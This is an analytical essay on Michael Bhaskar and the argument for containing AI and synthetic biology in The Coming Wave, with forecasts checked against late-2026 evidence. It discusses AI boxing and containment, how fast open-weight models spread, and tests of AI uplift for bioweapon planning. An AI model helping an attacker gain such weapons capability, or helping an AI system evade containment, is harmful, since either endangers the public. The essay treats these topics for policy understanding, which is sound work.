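# Michael Bhaskar and the argument for containing AI and synthetic biology

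## Michael Bhaskar's career and the road to The Coming Wave

Michael Bhaskar is a British writer, researcher and publisher. His best-known book is *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection AI. It is about artificial intelligence and synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological parts and organisms. The book argues that both will spread widely by default, that uncontrolled spread could end in catastrophe, and that the surveillance needed for total control could end in dystopia. It proposes containment, the ability to control, limit and, if necessary, close down a technology at any stage of its development or use.

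Bhaskar came to *The Coming Wave* from publishing. His previous book, *Human Frontiers* (2021), raised almost the opposite worry, that world-changing ideas were arriving too slowly.

### From ebooks to Microsoft AI

Bhaskar studied English literature at Oxford and then worked as a digital publisher, an economics researcher and a book reviewer, among other jobs. The most detailed account of those years, the speaker agency gspeakers' profile *Michael Bhaskar keynote speaker*, credits him with the first ebooks on the iPhone and the first choose-your-own-adventure app. Agencies write such profiles to win bookings, so these claims deserve a little caution. He later co-founded Canelo, a digital publishing company.

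Between 2017 and 2019, Bhaskar was a consultant writer in residence at DeepMind, Google's London AI lab. According to the World Economic Forum's *Mustafa Suleyman* profile, Suleyman ran DeepMind's applied division before moving to Google full-time in 2019, so the two men overlapped at the company.

Microsoft (2024) announced in March 2024 that Suleyman would join to lead Copilot, its AI assistant, and oversee the Bing and Edge teams. Bhaskar now works on strategy and communications at Microsoft AI, the division Suleyman has led, and according to gspeakers he heads a team there called MAI Futures, which does scenario planning and horizon scanning. Suleyman's job has since become more focused on the technology itself, and Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) gives his title as executive vice-president of frontier models and strategy, responsible for pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI far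 more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Bhaskar earns his living explaining AI for Microsoft, which builds and sells it, and where his co-author, Suleyman, is a senior executive. As a Microsoft strategist, he gains if readers think AI is momentous and if they conclude that large, responsible firms should steer it. The job cannot have shaped *The Coming Wave*, which came out before Microsoft hired Suleyman, but Suleyman was running Inflection AI by then, so he already had a commercial stake in AI. The best evidence of Bhaskar's own views is a podcast interview from early 2022, after he had left DeepMind and before Microsoft AI existed.

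### Filtering and amplifying

*The Content Machine* (2013), Bhaskar's first book, is an academic attempt to describe what publishers do in terms that would fit both a Renaissance printer and a website. He argues that they filter and amplify. A publisher turns down most of what arrives, then helps the chosen work reach more people than it would have reached unaided. Printing and binding are only means to that end. The theory's other two terms are "framing", the way a publisher packages and presents a work, and "models", the aims that guide its choices, such as profit, piety or politics.

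*Curation* (2016) applies the filtering half of Bhaskar's publishing theory to the whole economy. He argues that making more songs, clothes or articles creates value when they are scarce, but once people have more than they can look at, value shifts to whoever selects and arranges them. The book is aimed at business readers and traces how the word "curation" spread from museums to shops and streaming services. Bhaskar recommends combining algorithms with human curators. Algorithms can sort millions of items for millions of users at a cost no staff of editors could match, while people are better at context and taste, and at picking something a customer's past behaviour would never have suggested. He returned to amplification, the other half of the theory, five years later under another name.

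### What makes an idea big

In *Human Frontiers*, Bhaskar asks why big ideas seem to have become rarer. In his summary of the book, he defines a big idea as one that moves the limit of what people can do, know or make. He thinks researchers can partly measure this, for instance by ranking patents by influence and taking the top 1 or 5 percent.

He gave a fuller definition of a big idea in a 2022 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Bhaskar on Big Ideas and the Great Stagnation*. An idea passes through three stages. First, somebody conceives it, usually by combining older ideas. Next, somebody executes it, by writing the paper or building the prototype. Finally, it wins "purchase", meaning that people take it up widely. Without purchase, even a clever idea is stuck and does not qualify as big. Purchase applies the concept of a publisher's amplification to the history of thought.

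His example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The idea of innate rights dates back at least to the Enlightenment. After the Second World War, a United Nations committee led by Eleanor Roosevelt debated it and drafted a declaration, which the General Assembly adopted in 1948. Nuclear physics moved even faster. Ernest Rutherford described the atomic nucleus in 1911, the idea of a chain reaction came in 1933, the United States tested a bomb in 1945, and by the mid-1950s reactors were supplying electricity to the grid. Bhaskar treats that pace as the benchmark that later decades failed to meet.

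His evidence of failure is broad but uneven. Productivity has grown much more slowly since the early 1970s than in the decades just after the war, as EIG's *The economics of innovation* (2023) also notes. Transport went from horses to a Moon landing within about one lifetime, and has since become safer and more efficient, but no new mode of travel has appeared. Energy use per person in rich countries rose until about 1970 and then flattened; if it had kept rising, those countries would now have about thirty times as much energy. He also thinks popular music sounds much as it did twenty years ago.

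The last of these is a matter of taste. Patent offices open a new class when an invention fits none of the old ones, and Bhaskar notes that new classes have not been appearing any faster. A steady rate does not by itself show a slowdown. It becomes troubling only when compared with the much larger number of people now doing research, and that comparison is the strongest part of his case. He also exempts digital technology from the slowdown, accepting that new ideas there have boomed for forty years.

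### Why ideas might be getting harder

Some of the causes Bhaskar gives come from the nature of knowledge. People find the easier ideas first. He borrows an image from the economist Charles Jones, of a lake where the first anglers catch the slow fish and everyone afterwards needs a better rod. Another cause is the "burden of knowledge", meaning that each generation has to learn a growing body of earlier discoveries before it can add anything. Bhaskar reckons that a researcher now needs almost fifteen years before applying for a grant. By then the researcher has specialised, and somebody who has spent a career on one tiny molecule is badly placed to come up with a theory as broad as natural selection.

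Bhaskar also blames institutions, which he thinks have grown timid. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, gave its scientists extraordinary freedom, and they produced the transistor and information theory. The world economy is many times larger than it was in the 1940s, but Bhaskar sees about the same number of corporate labs of that quality. Universities hire researchers based on citations, and exploratory work can attract fewer of them. In medicine, roughly the first fifteen liver-transplant patients died, and regulators today would have stopped the trial well before the sixteenth.

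Fin Moorhouse, one of the podcast's hosts, pointed out a weakness in this argument. Inventors have always captured only a small share of the value of their inventions, so that problem may explain why big ideas are slow to come but hardly explains why they are slowing down. Bhaskar replied that shareholders, funders and university managers used to measure less and now demand returns on narrow metrics, which is plausible, though he offered no figures for it.

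Good figures support the claim about knowledge. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, defines research productivity as the growth rate of some output divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. (The effective number is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker.) The paper's most famous case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years. The industry kept up this growth, about 35 percent a year, for decades, but the effective number of researchers grew about eighteenfold between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s. Research productivity therefore fell to about one-eighteenth of its old level, halving roughly every ten years. The paper also reports declines in research productivity for crop yields and medicine. Bhaskar told Hear This Idea that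 he was already well into his own research when the paper appeared, and that he seized on it as a fully worked example of his thesis.

A sceptic can object to measuring progress in doublings. Doubling the transistors on a chip meant adding a few thousand in 1971 and billions in 2014, so measured by transistors added, each researcher has become vastly more productive. Thomas Philippon makes a related argument about whole economies in *Additive Growth* (2022). He argues that their productivity has tended to rise by steady amounts, not steady percentages, so a falling percentage is to be expected and is no sign of decay. The eighteenfold figure supports the claim that exponential growth is expensive to sustain, but not the stronger claim that ideas are running out.

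The physicist David Deutsch holds that progress is in an important sense boundless. Bhaskar disagreed, pointing to people's narrow senses and weak working memory, and calling it arrogant to suppose that an evolved survival mechanism could understand everything. Moorhouse sided with Deutsch, saying that people build instruments to extend their senses and storage to extend their memory, and that a slow computer can run any program a fast one can, given time. Bhaskar replied that he did not hold his view at all strongly. His wider argument does not depend on it, because each discovery may still take more effort than the last even if there is no final limit to discovery.

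### AI as the better fishing rod

*Human Frontiers* ends hopefully. Bhaskar expected a "Great Acceleration" to come from many more countries reaching the frontier of research and from new tools, chiefly AI. If the problem is that no human can absorb enough knowledge, a machine that can absorb more addresses it directly.

His leading example was AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that learned to predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists could read the chain from DNA, but for fifty years they had no reliable way to predict its shape.

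He also described an algorithm trained on some 3 million materials-science papers. The description fits work that Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues published in 2019, though their model was trained on abstracts, not whole papers. It represented words as points in a mathematical space, with words that occur in similar contexts near one another. The names of some materials landed close to words for a useful property before anyone had reported that the materials had it. When the researchers tested the method by hiding everything published after a given year, the model's top candidates turned up in later studies far more often than expected by chance. The model also learned the structure of the periodic table, which the researchers had not supplied.

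Bhaskar made this bet in 2021, and results since then have supported it. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a very hard problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, and which human mathematicians had settled in three dimensions only the year before. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), the models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed a day later.

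Although a human posed the problem, the proof fits Bhaskar's idea of a conception, which includes any important new combination of older ideas. The Lean version is a complete execution. The proof has had little time to gain purchase, having been public for less than six weeks by early December. A proof checker settles whether a theorem is true, but mathematicians still have to understand the argument, teach it and build on it. If purchase means changing how people live, few theorems achieve it quickly or at all. AlphaFold is much further along. Biologists use its predictions routinely, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AI has therefore done what Bhaskar hoped for in conception and execution, and much faster than the Manhattan Project. But purchase still depends on the institutions he thought too cautious, and producing proofs faster does not change them.

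### The missing "we"

Moorhouse and his co-host Luca Righetti released the interview on 1 February 2022. They probably recorded it around the turn of the year, because Bhaskar refers to DeepMind's collaboration with mathematicians, published in December 2021, as a few weeks old. When they opened by asking what question was occupying him, he said he was just starting a project on the "macro governance" of technology, meant to avoid bad long-term outcomes.

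Then he complained that writers on technology keep telling their readers that because we created it, we can ultimately control it. He called this ridiculous: "who is the 'we'?" Humanity is a crowd of people with different incentives, working against one another, and appealing to "we" does nothing to organise them. He saw the challenge as creating a "we" that could act.

He mentioned neither Suleyman nor a book, but the subject and the date both fit *The Coming Wave*, which reached American shops in September 2023. The book describes Suleyman warning a boardroom of technology founders, some years after DeepMind began, that AI would destroy jobs and concentrate power. They responded with blank stares. Shortly before the pandemic, he attended a seminar where a professor described how cheap DNA synthesisers were becoming and argued that a single person probably already had the means to kill a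 billion people. The other guests quibbled and went to dinner. Suleyman writes that he had been making the book's argument in private for a decade. Neither man's account covers who approached whom.

### Who wrote it

The title page reads "Mustafa Suleyman with Michael Bhaskar". In trade publishing, "with" usually marks a collaborator who is not the book's narrator. That collaborator may have done anything from helping with a draft to writing most of the text. Suleyman is the "I" throughout, but both men hold the copyright, which suggests Bhaskar was more a partner than a hired writer.

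Sources differ in how they credit Bhaskar for *The Coming Wave*. The World Economic Forum calls Suleyman "the author" and leaves Bhaskar out. A review from Air University, the US Air Force's university, prints the full credit but then describes the book as Suleyman's. The audiobook lists both men as authors, and Suleyman reads it. In a short summary for the Next Big Idea Club, Bhaskar and Suleyman appear as co-authors and write as "we" ("We propose containment as the answer"), and Bhaskar reads the recording.

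None of this establishes which of the two men drafted which chapter, or who first made containment central. Only the prologue has a clearly identified writer, which the book says is an AI. It therefore makes sense to treat the book's claims as joint and to credit Bhaskar alone only with what he said or wrote alone. Their partnership has lasted, and both men went on to work at Microsoft AI.

### A change of mind?

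An interview Bhaskar gave between the two books suggests that his views changed less sharply than the books' arguments did. *Human Frontiers* (2021) was about too little invention and too much caution, while *The Coming Wave* (2023) was about powerful inventions that nobody controlled. Asked in the interview whether speeding up progress across the board was a good thing, Bhaskar said there was nothing innately good about big ideas and gave nuclear weapons as his example. He thought big ideas worth having "on net", partly because he believed that stagnating societies end in collapse, a belief he and Suleyman repeat in *The Coming Wave*. He admitted that in *Human Frontiers* he "just didn't even really go there" on managing dangerous ideas. He added that nobody really knew how to govern AI, and that doing so would itself take a big idea. *The Coming Wave* takes up the problem of managing dangerous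 ideas, and its two central technologies, AI and synthetic biology, were both already on the earlier book's list of hopeful new tools.

Bhaskar's opinion on the value of invention mostly stayed the same, though his emphasis changed. His position on restricting technology changed more. *Human Frontiers* counted a safety-first, heavily regulated culture among the causes of stagnation. The programme he and Suleyman set out two years later includes government licensing, choke points to buy time for regulators, and a culture that takes precaution seriously. A defender could say that the first book is about how societies fund research and the second about how they release its most dangerous products. That distinction explains how he could object to timid grant committees and still favour containment. It explains his views on precaution less well, because precaution has to apply to laboratory research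 if it is to stop anything.

The books also disagree about how reliably technologies spread. *Human Frontiers* describes many that stalled, such as fusion power, flying cars, and reactors small enough to fit in a vehicle. *The Coming Wave* bases its argument on proliferation, the spread of a technology as it gets cheaper and easier to use, and treats this as close to a law for almost every foundational technology in history. Bhaskar's exemption for digital technology reduces the conflict, since AI is software and can spread as software does. Synthetic biology needs laboratories and materials, so it is less clear whether it will spread or stall.

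## Why the book says AI and synthetic biology resist containment

*The Coming Wave* was going to be called "Containment Is Not Possible" until January 2023, Bhaskar said late that year on a podcast from the asset manager Schroders. He called the phrase a provocation meant to show how hard containment would be, but added that containment must be possible if people are to have any grounds for optimism. The phrase is now the title of the first chapter, and most of the book argues for it.

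### What the book means by containment

The book's idea of containment includes technical safety, new forms of company ownership and new kinds of accountability as well as laws, and it calls all of these necessary but not sufficient. A strict AI law could still fail to contain the technology if developers abroad ignored the law or nobody knew how to shut down a system that was doing harm.

Containment, as the book uses the term, is an ability rather than a ban, and a society that has it may still choose to leave a technology unrestricted. Suleyman (2025), in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave*, says that containment sometimes means stopping a technology from spreading in the first place. But the book predicts that general moratoriums will fail, and argues that they would be dangerous if they succeeded.

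AI safety researchers also talk about "boxing" an AI, which means running it on isolated machines with few channels to the outside world. The book recommends more of this kind of physical separation. But boxing one system doesn't stop a rival laboratory from building the same system without a box. Containment applies to a whole technology, and so to everyone who makes or uses it.

The book is inconsistent about how much control is enough. In the long extracts that make up Principus' *Mustafa Suleyman, Michael Bhaskar*, containment mostly means "meaningful control", such as the ability to stop a particular use or keep a tool away from people who would use it to do harm. Yet the book discounts past successes because none of them halted a whole wave of general-purpose technology, a test that almost nothing could pass. The history is more encouraging by the looser standard, which is also the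 one the book's own proposals aim for.

The case against containment has four premises:

1. Useful technologies get cheaper and easier to use, and so they spread.
2. People who have tried to stop them have nearly always failed.
3. AI, synthetic biology and the technologies around them have four features that make them harder to contain than their predecessors.
4. The incentives to build them are too strong for any one country or company to resist.

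The book argues from experience that containment is not possible "in our current world". Such an argument can make the conclusion likely but cannot prove it.

### Why technologies spread

Carl Benz had sold 69 cars by 1893 and only 1,709 by 1900. Henry Ford's Model T arrived in 1908, the assembly line made it cheap, and the world now has about 2 billion combustion engines. The book says inventions normally spread this way, because demand pushes producers to cut costs and lower costs create more demand. It cites the economist William Nordhaus, who calculated that the labour needed for 54 minutes of good artificial light in the eighteenth century now buys more than fifty years of it.

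The book defines a wave as a cluster of technologies around one or more "general-purpose" ones, such as steam power or electricity, that make many other inventions possible. It cites a study that counts only twenty-four general-purpose technologies in all of human history. Seven appeared in the ten thousand years before 1000 BCE, six between 1700 and 1900, and seven in the last hundred years. That looks like a sharp acceleration, but the count depends on what is treated as a single technology, and people tend to draw finer distinctions among recent inventions than among ancient ones.

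In *AI's Wave* (2024), a review for Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs write that professional historians of technology would call the wave metaphor simplistic. They don't explain why, but the likely objections are easy to identify. The historian David Edgerton, for example, has long argued that histories built around inventions overlook how long old tools stay in use. The German army of the Second World War relied heavily on horses. The metaphor also suggests a force of nature, but companies and governments chose to build the railways and the power grids.

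The argument depends only on the claim that useful things get cheaper and spread, not on the metaphor. But the evidence for that claim comes mostly from technologies that succeeded. Suleyman and Bhaskar apply their near-law to "foundational" technologies and define a wave as the worldwide spread of a generation of technology, so an invention that stalled would never have become foundational or formed a wave. A fair test would start with every invention that looked promising and count how many spread. Suleyman and Bhaskar do not attempt this, and Bhaskar's own list of stalled technologies in *Human Frontiers* suggests that many did not spread.

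### Five attempts to say no

The Ottoman Empire is one of the book's examples of failed resistance. Juma (2016) writes that the empire forbade printing the Koran for nearly 400 years, but says only that Sultan Selim I is "said to" have issued the famous decree of 1515. Jewish and Armenian printers worked in Istanbul during this period. Printing eventually prevailed, but the court did not license a press for Ottoman Turkish books until the 1720s, more than two centuries late.

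Tokugawa Japan held out for about as long. From the 1630s its rulers expelled most Europeans and confined the remaining Western trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki, a policy that lasted until American warships forced the country open in the 1850s. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, had much less success. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death and sent in troops.

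The book treats all three cases as failures of containment, but they failed for different reasons. The Luddites were workers resisting a technology that the state wanted, so their defeat is little evidence of what a state could do if it took their side. Japan shows that a country can keep a technology out until a rival comes back with better guns. The Ottomans delayed the printing press for about two hundred years, and most people worried about the most dangerous uses of AI would consider a delay that long a triumph. The better reason to doubt that these precedents apply to AI is that the Ottoman and Japanese rulers had to watch presses and ports, whereas an AI model is a file that can be copied and sent electronically.

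Nuclear weapons are the book's best example of containment. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s; today nine do. The book credits deliberate policy by the nuclear powers, helped by the weapons' extreme complexity and cost. The record also includes some frightening luck, as in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Bhaskar told Schroders that "we've not really done a great job" even with nuclear weapons.

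The Montreal Protocol of 1987 went better. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in fridges and aerosols that were destroying the ozone layer. The book mentions it as a rare success but says little about why it worked. Fairly few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support controls. Substitutes were being developed. Scientists could measure the damage and had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and a later fund helped poorer countries comply.

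AI shares some of these advantages while a model is being trained. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres that are hard to hide, and Bhaskar estimated that perhaps five to ten organisations could do it from scratch. At this stage, AI resembles uranium enrichment more than the book's gloomier passages suggest. The resemblance ends once the model is finished, because anyone who gets the file can copy it at almost no cost. The comparison with CFCs fails even before that, because a fridge works just as well with another coolant, but nobody has a substitute for AI that does the same work without the risks. Governments also disagree about how large those risks are.

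Synthetic biology falls somewhere in between. Inspectors can in principle track its machines and chemicals, though the book points out that a benchtop DNA synthesiser costs only a few tens of thousands of dollars. Efforts to restrain its use have also had mixed results. Scientists broadly agreed that nobody should yet create babies with edited genes, but a researcher in China did so in 2018, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for it.

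### Four features of the coming wave

The first of the book's four features is asymmetry, meaning that a small group or a single act can have enormous effects. Its main example, from robotics, is the use of consumer drones early in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. An improvised force of soldiers, programmers and drone hobbyists fitted the drones with small explosives, destroyed vehicles and a supply base, and helped turn back a far larger army. Elsewhere, armies have fired $3 million missiles at cheap drones. One person could use a capable AI model to probe thousands of computer networks at once, while each network's owner has to defend every weak point.

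"Hyper-evolution" means very fast improvement that branches into new areas. The computing power used to train the best AI models grew about a billionfold in less than ten years. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $1 billion in 2003 to well under $1,000 by 2022. Energy has changed more slowly, but the cost of solar power still fell from $4.88 per watt in 2000 to 38 cents in 2019. The book predicts that these trends will reinforce one another, as when an AI system sifted 100 million molecules in 2020 and found a new antibiotic, halicin.

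A language model has thousands of uses, far more than a simple tool such as a hammer. The book calls such technologies "omni-use" rather than the more familiar "dual-use", which covers only civilian and military purposes. DeepMind's Gato, an early general-purpose AI, could perform about 600 tasks. Synthetic biologists can use the same basic techniques to make medicines, industrial chemicals, a way of storing data in DNA or, in the book's worst case, an engineered pathogen. Quantum computers, which calculate using the odd behaviour of subatomic particles, could help chemists model molecules and help spies break codes. A regulator who bans such a tool to prevent its harmful uses also loses the beneficial ones.

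The last feature is autonomy, or acting without constant human approval. AI systems pursue goals that people set, but they learn their own ways of reaching them, which their makers often cannot explain. Living things are more literally autonomous. In 2010 Craig Venter's team put a near copy of a bacterium's genome into another cell, and the cell began to reproduce.

Some of these features support the argument more than others. The book concedes that asymmetry and omni-use belong to some extent to all technology, as gunpowder and electricity show. Hyper-evolution is a matter of degree. Only autonomy is new in kind, since earlier machines such as the printing press could not choose what to produce. The features also fit AI better than the rest of the wave. Robots cost money to build however good their software gets, and quantum computers remain specialised machines. The Air University review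 complains that the book lacks detailed discussion of synthetic biology. This gap matters because falling sequencing costs make DNA cheaper to read but don't show how easily an amateur could design an organism that works.

### Why nobody wants to stop

National rivalry is the first of the incentives. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion of the board game Go in Seoul, and in 2017 it beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, in China. The book calls this China's "Sputnik moment". Two months later Beijing published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Each government races because it assumes the others are racing, which makes the assumption true.

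Profit is the most persistent incentive. The book quotes a forecast that AI will add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Researchers also build careers by publishing, and DeepMind found early on that leading scientists chose employers partly on whether they could publish. Another incentive is ego, which the book says people underrate. Scientists want to be first. The final incentive is need. Corn yields per hectare in the United States have tripled in fifty years, and a warming world with an ageing population will need more gains of that kind.

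One of these incentives, the culture of openness in research, has weakened since 2023. The leading American labs now publish much less about how they build their best models, so openness can give way when secrecy is more profitable. The book accepts that political will could rein in research, business and ego, but not rivalry between states, so its argument depends mostly on that rivalry. Bhaskar told Schroders that if the Americans stop, the Chinese will lead, and if the Chinese back off, somebody else will step in.

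That shows why no single country can contain AI by stopping alone, but it leaves open whether countries could stop together, which is how the Montreal Protocol worked and how the nuclear powers limited the spread of their weapons. The four premises support the conclusion that containment is impossible for anyone acting alone and very hard, with few precedents, for everyone acting together, which is a narrower claim than the first chapter's title.

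### From Atari to artificial capable intelligence

The book tells the history of AI largely through DeepMind. In 2012 the company's DQN program was learning to play old Atari games, and its far-from-obvious strategy for *Breakout* startled Suleyman. The same year AlexNet, a neural network built at the University of Toronto, greatly improved image recognition and turned the field towards learning from data. AlphaGo learned from 150,000 human games of Go, then played millions against copies of itself and found moves that experts had missed for centuries. The book presents DQN and AlphaGo as early signs of a larger wave. Its account then turns to language models, starting in 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, a design that learns which earlier words matter most for predicting the next one. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside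 a model, and ChatGPT brought the technology to the public in 2022.

The book argues that the next stage is artificial capable intelligence (ACI), AI that can achieve complex goals with little supervision. The term covers the stage between the chatbots of 2023 and human-level general AI. Suleyman thinks people wrongly treat general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks, and he would rather ask what a system can accomplish.

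Alan Turing's 1950 test was whether a machine could pass for a person in a text conversation. Language models had all but passed it when Suleyman (2023) proposed a new one in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*. He would give an AI $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The AI would have to research and design a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. People could approve certain steps, open the bank account and sign documents. Suleyman thought a pass could be "as little as two years away", and suggested a pause before anyone released such a system.

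The test has the merit of measuring what an AI does, but its results are noisy. Most competent shopkeepers could not multiply their money tenfold in a few months, so an AI that failed might still be a good worker, and one that passed might have been lucky. If a thousand AIs took the test at once, they would compete away one another's profits.

The book says little about AI more advanced than ACI. When asked on the podcast whether this might be the last wave, with superintelligence inventing everything else in a day, Bhaskar said that he and Suleyman had been careful not to go that far: "We're always staying this side of the sort of superintelligence." He compared it to a black hole, from which no information comes out, and called anything said about the far side pure speculation. This restraint makes the case for containment easier to accept, because readers can worry about cheap and capable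 machines without believing in runaway ones. But it also leaves out the case where containment would be hardest. The book says only briefly that human-level general AI would pose worse problems than anything people have faced.

### How the forecasts look in late 2026

Bhaskar also told Schroders that other developers recreate the most powerful models "within months, sometimes weeks" and release them openly, after which everyone effectively has them. This claim can now be checked against open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the release date of each major open-weight model with that of the first public proprietary model that scored at least as high on the same index.

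| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

Other estimates are mostly similar. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be more accurate because developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen.

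Bhaskar was right that the gap can be months, but his estimate of weeks was too short. He also exaggerated in saying "everyone," because the largest open models need expensive hardware to run. Several makers of open models are large companies that train their own models rather than always copying others. Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer. Still, nobody can recall a model file once thousands of people have downloaded it. Controls that apply only to the leading labs delay the spread of these capabilities by somewhere between two and ten months.

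The forecast of ACI has held up fairly well, though it set the date too early. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Those are complex goals, though a launch announcement shows a product at its best. They are also engineering problems, whereas Suleyman's imaginary shopkeeper has to decide what to sell and then find people to buy it.

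In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It found suppliers and took orders, but it also sold stock below cost, gave discounts to staff who asked, and lost money. That model is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of what today's models could do. Nobody appears to have published a successful run of the $1 million test, and the two years Suleyman allowed for it ended in July 2025. By January 2024 he was already allowing more time. *Mustafa Suleyman's AI predictions*, a news story from that month, reports that he expected AI to create and run its own business within five years, a deadline still more than two years away.

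In his longest-range forecast, Bhaskar told Schroders that he would find it strange if AI could not do most of what people can do in 20 years' time. He called it wishful thinking to take comfort, as people often do, in the idea that machines automate tasks while a job is more than the sum of its tasks. Even if a tenth of an organisation's roles proved irreplaceable, the other nine-tenths might slowly disappear over those two decades, which he thought was too fast for society to adapt. He expected legal work and financial advice to be among the first uses of ACI, though he noted that both professions are good at protecting their position.

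The forecast is easier to believe for work done on a screen. Physical work depends on robots, which Bhaskar saw improving faster than before but getting cheaper more slowly than computer chips. Even when a machine can do a job, the person doing it may not lose it. The economist David Autor argues that new technology raises incomes and so creates demand for new kinds of labour. The book argues, as its best guess, that this time the new jobs will be too few and come too late.

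## The dilemma between catastrophe and dystopia

*The Coming Wave* predicts that if containment fails, and AI and synthetic biology spread the way cars and electric light did, somebody will eventually cause mass harm with them, on purpose or by accident. A government could try to prevent this by controlling every laboratory and computer, but it would have to watch everybody to do so. Refusing to build the technologies would also be harmful, according to the book, because societies without new technology stagnate and decline. Suleyman and Bhaskar call this choice among three bad outcomes "the dilemma". They hope for a "narrow path", a balance of openness and closure that avoids both catastrophe and dystopia.

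Governments can take a middle course between complete openness and complete closure, as they already do when they let people buy fertiliser, sedatives and light aircraft under partial controls. The book accepts this, but its dilemma depends on the prediction that a middle course will become harder to maintain as the tools get cheaper and more powerful.

Cheaper technology raises the risk of catastrophe by giving more people the means to cause one. If 1,000 people have the means, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the yearly risk is about 0.1 percent, or nearly 10 percent over a century. If a million people have the means, the risk is 63 percent in a single year. These figures assume that defences never improve. If the yearly risk starts at 1 percent and halves every ten years, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is about 14 percent. The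 book says that each disaster may be unlikely and that catastrophe or dystopia will come "sooner or later". Both can be true, but only if the yearly risk does not fall quickly enough to keep the total risk low.

### Reading and writing DNA

Governments used to control dangerous germs largely by controlling samples, which sat in a limited number of freezers. Cheap sequencing turned genomes into data that researchers share freely, and a laboratory can now use cheap synthesis to turn that data back into DNA, so it may not need a sample.

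The cost of the next step, which Nathan Gardels describes in *Containing AI In Open Societies* as booting up life in the lab, has not fallen as quickly. Turning a strand of DNA into a living organism takes equipment, practice and many failed attempts. The professor whose seminar alarmed Suleyman thought that graduate training, or enough enthusiasm for learning online, would be sufficient. Many biologists would say this overestimates what amateurs can do.

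The book warns of accidents as well as attacks. Far more people handle dangerous germs to prevent disease than to spread it, and any of them can make a mistake. Suleyman uses the term "revenge effects" for cases where a technology defeats its own purpose, as when overuse of antibiotics makes them less effective. A laboratory that made a virus more contagious to study it, and then let it escape, would produce a much worse revenge effect.

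Laboratories have had deadly accidents. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. A flu strain that spread around the world in 1977 was so similar to strains from about 1950 that many researchers suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. According to a Spectator review of a book by the journalist Annie Jacobsen, American security officials rate biological weapons a greater overall threat than nuclear ones because somebody is more likely to use them, deliberately or accidentally.

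### The case of Aum Shinrikyo

The book's main example of deliberate attackers is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult led by Shoko Asahara. The cult had at least ten thousand members, some of them trained scientists, and a reported fortune of more than a billion dollars. In March 1995 its members released a hastily made, impure batch of the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. The attack killed 12 people and injured nearly 6,000, according to The Japan Times' *An unnerving glance into the abyss* (1999), a review of Robert Jay Lifton's book on Aum. Lifton writes that Asahara had ordered 70 tons of sarin to spray on Tokyo, which Lifton thought could have killed virtually everyone in the city.

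Aum supports part of the book's warning by showing that organised groups sometimes want to kill on that scale. The book presents the rarity of such groups as somewhat reassuring, but argues that the difficulty of getting powerful weapons used to hold them back and that the coming wave will make those weapons easier to get.

But Aum was rich, and its main problem was a lack of skill. Its experiments often went wrong, and villagers near its compound once saw members in laboratory coats and masks run out of the building where it was making chemical weapons. Its efforts with biological weapons, which are closer to the danger described in the book, killed nobody. A cheaper DNA synthesiser would not supply the missing skill, although AI might.

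### Does AI supply the skill?

On written tests, AI seems to help people with the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. In 2025 the biosecurity group SecureBio and its partners tested AI models on practical problems from virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model got about 44 percent right, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions matched to their own specialities. In a trial Anthropic ran the same year, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used its Claude Opus 4 model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would seriously help an attacker.

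Results from real laboratories have been less alarming. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave about 150 novices practical tasks that stood in for building a virus. About 5 percent of those with AI models completed the core sequence, compared with nearly 7 percent of those with only the internet. The AI users did slightly better on four of the five tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

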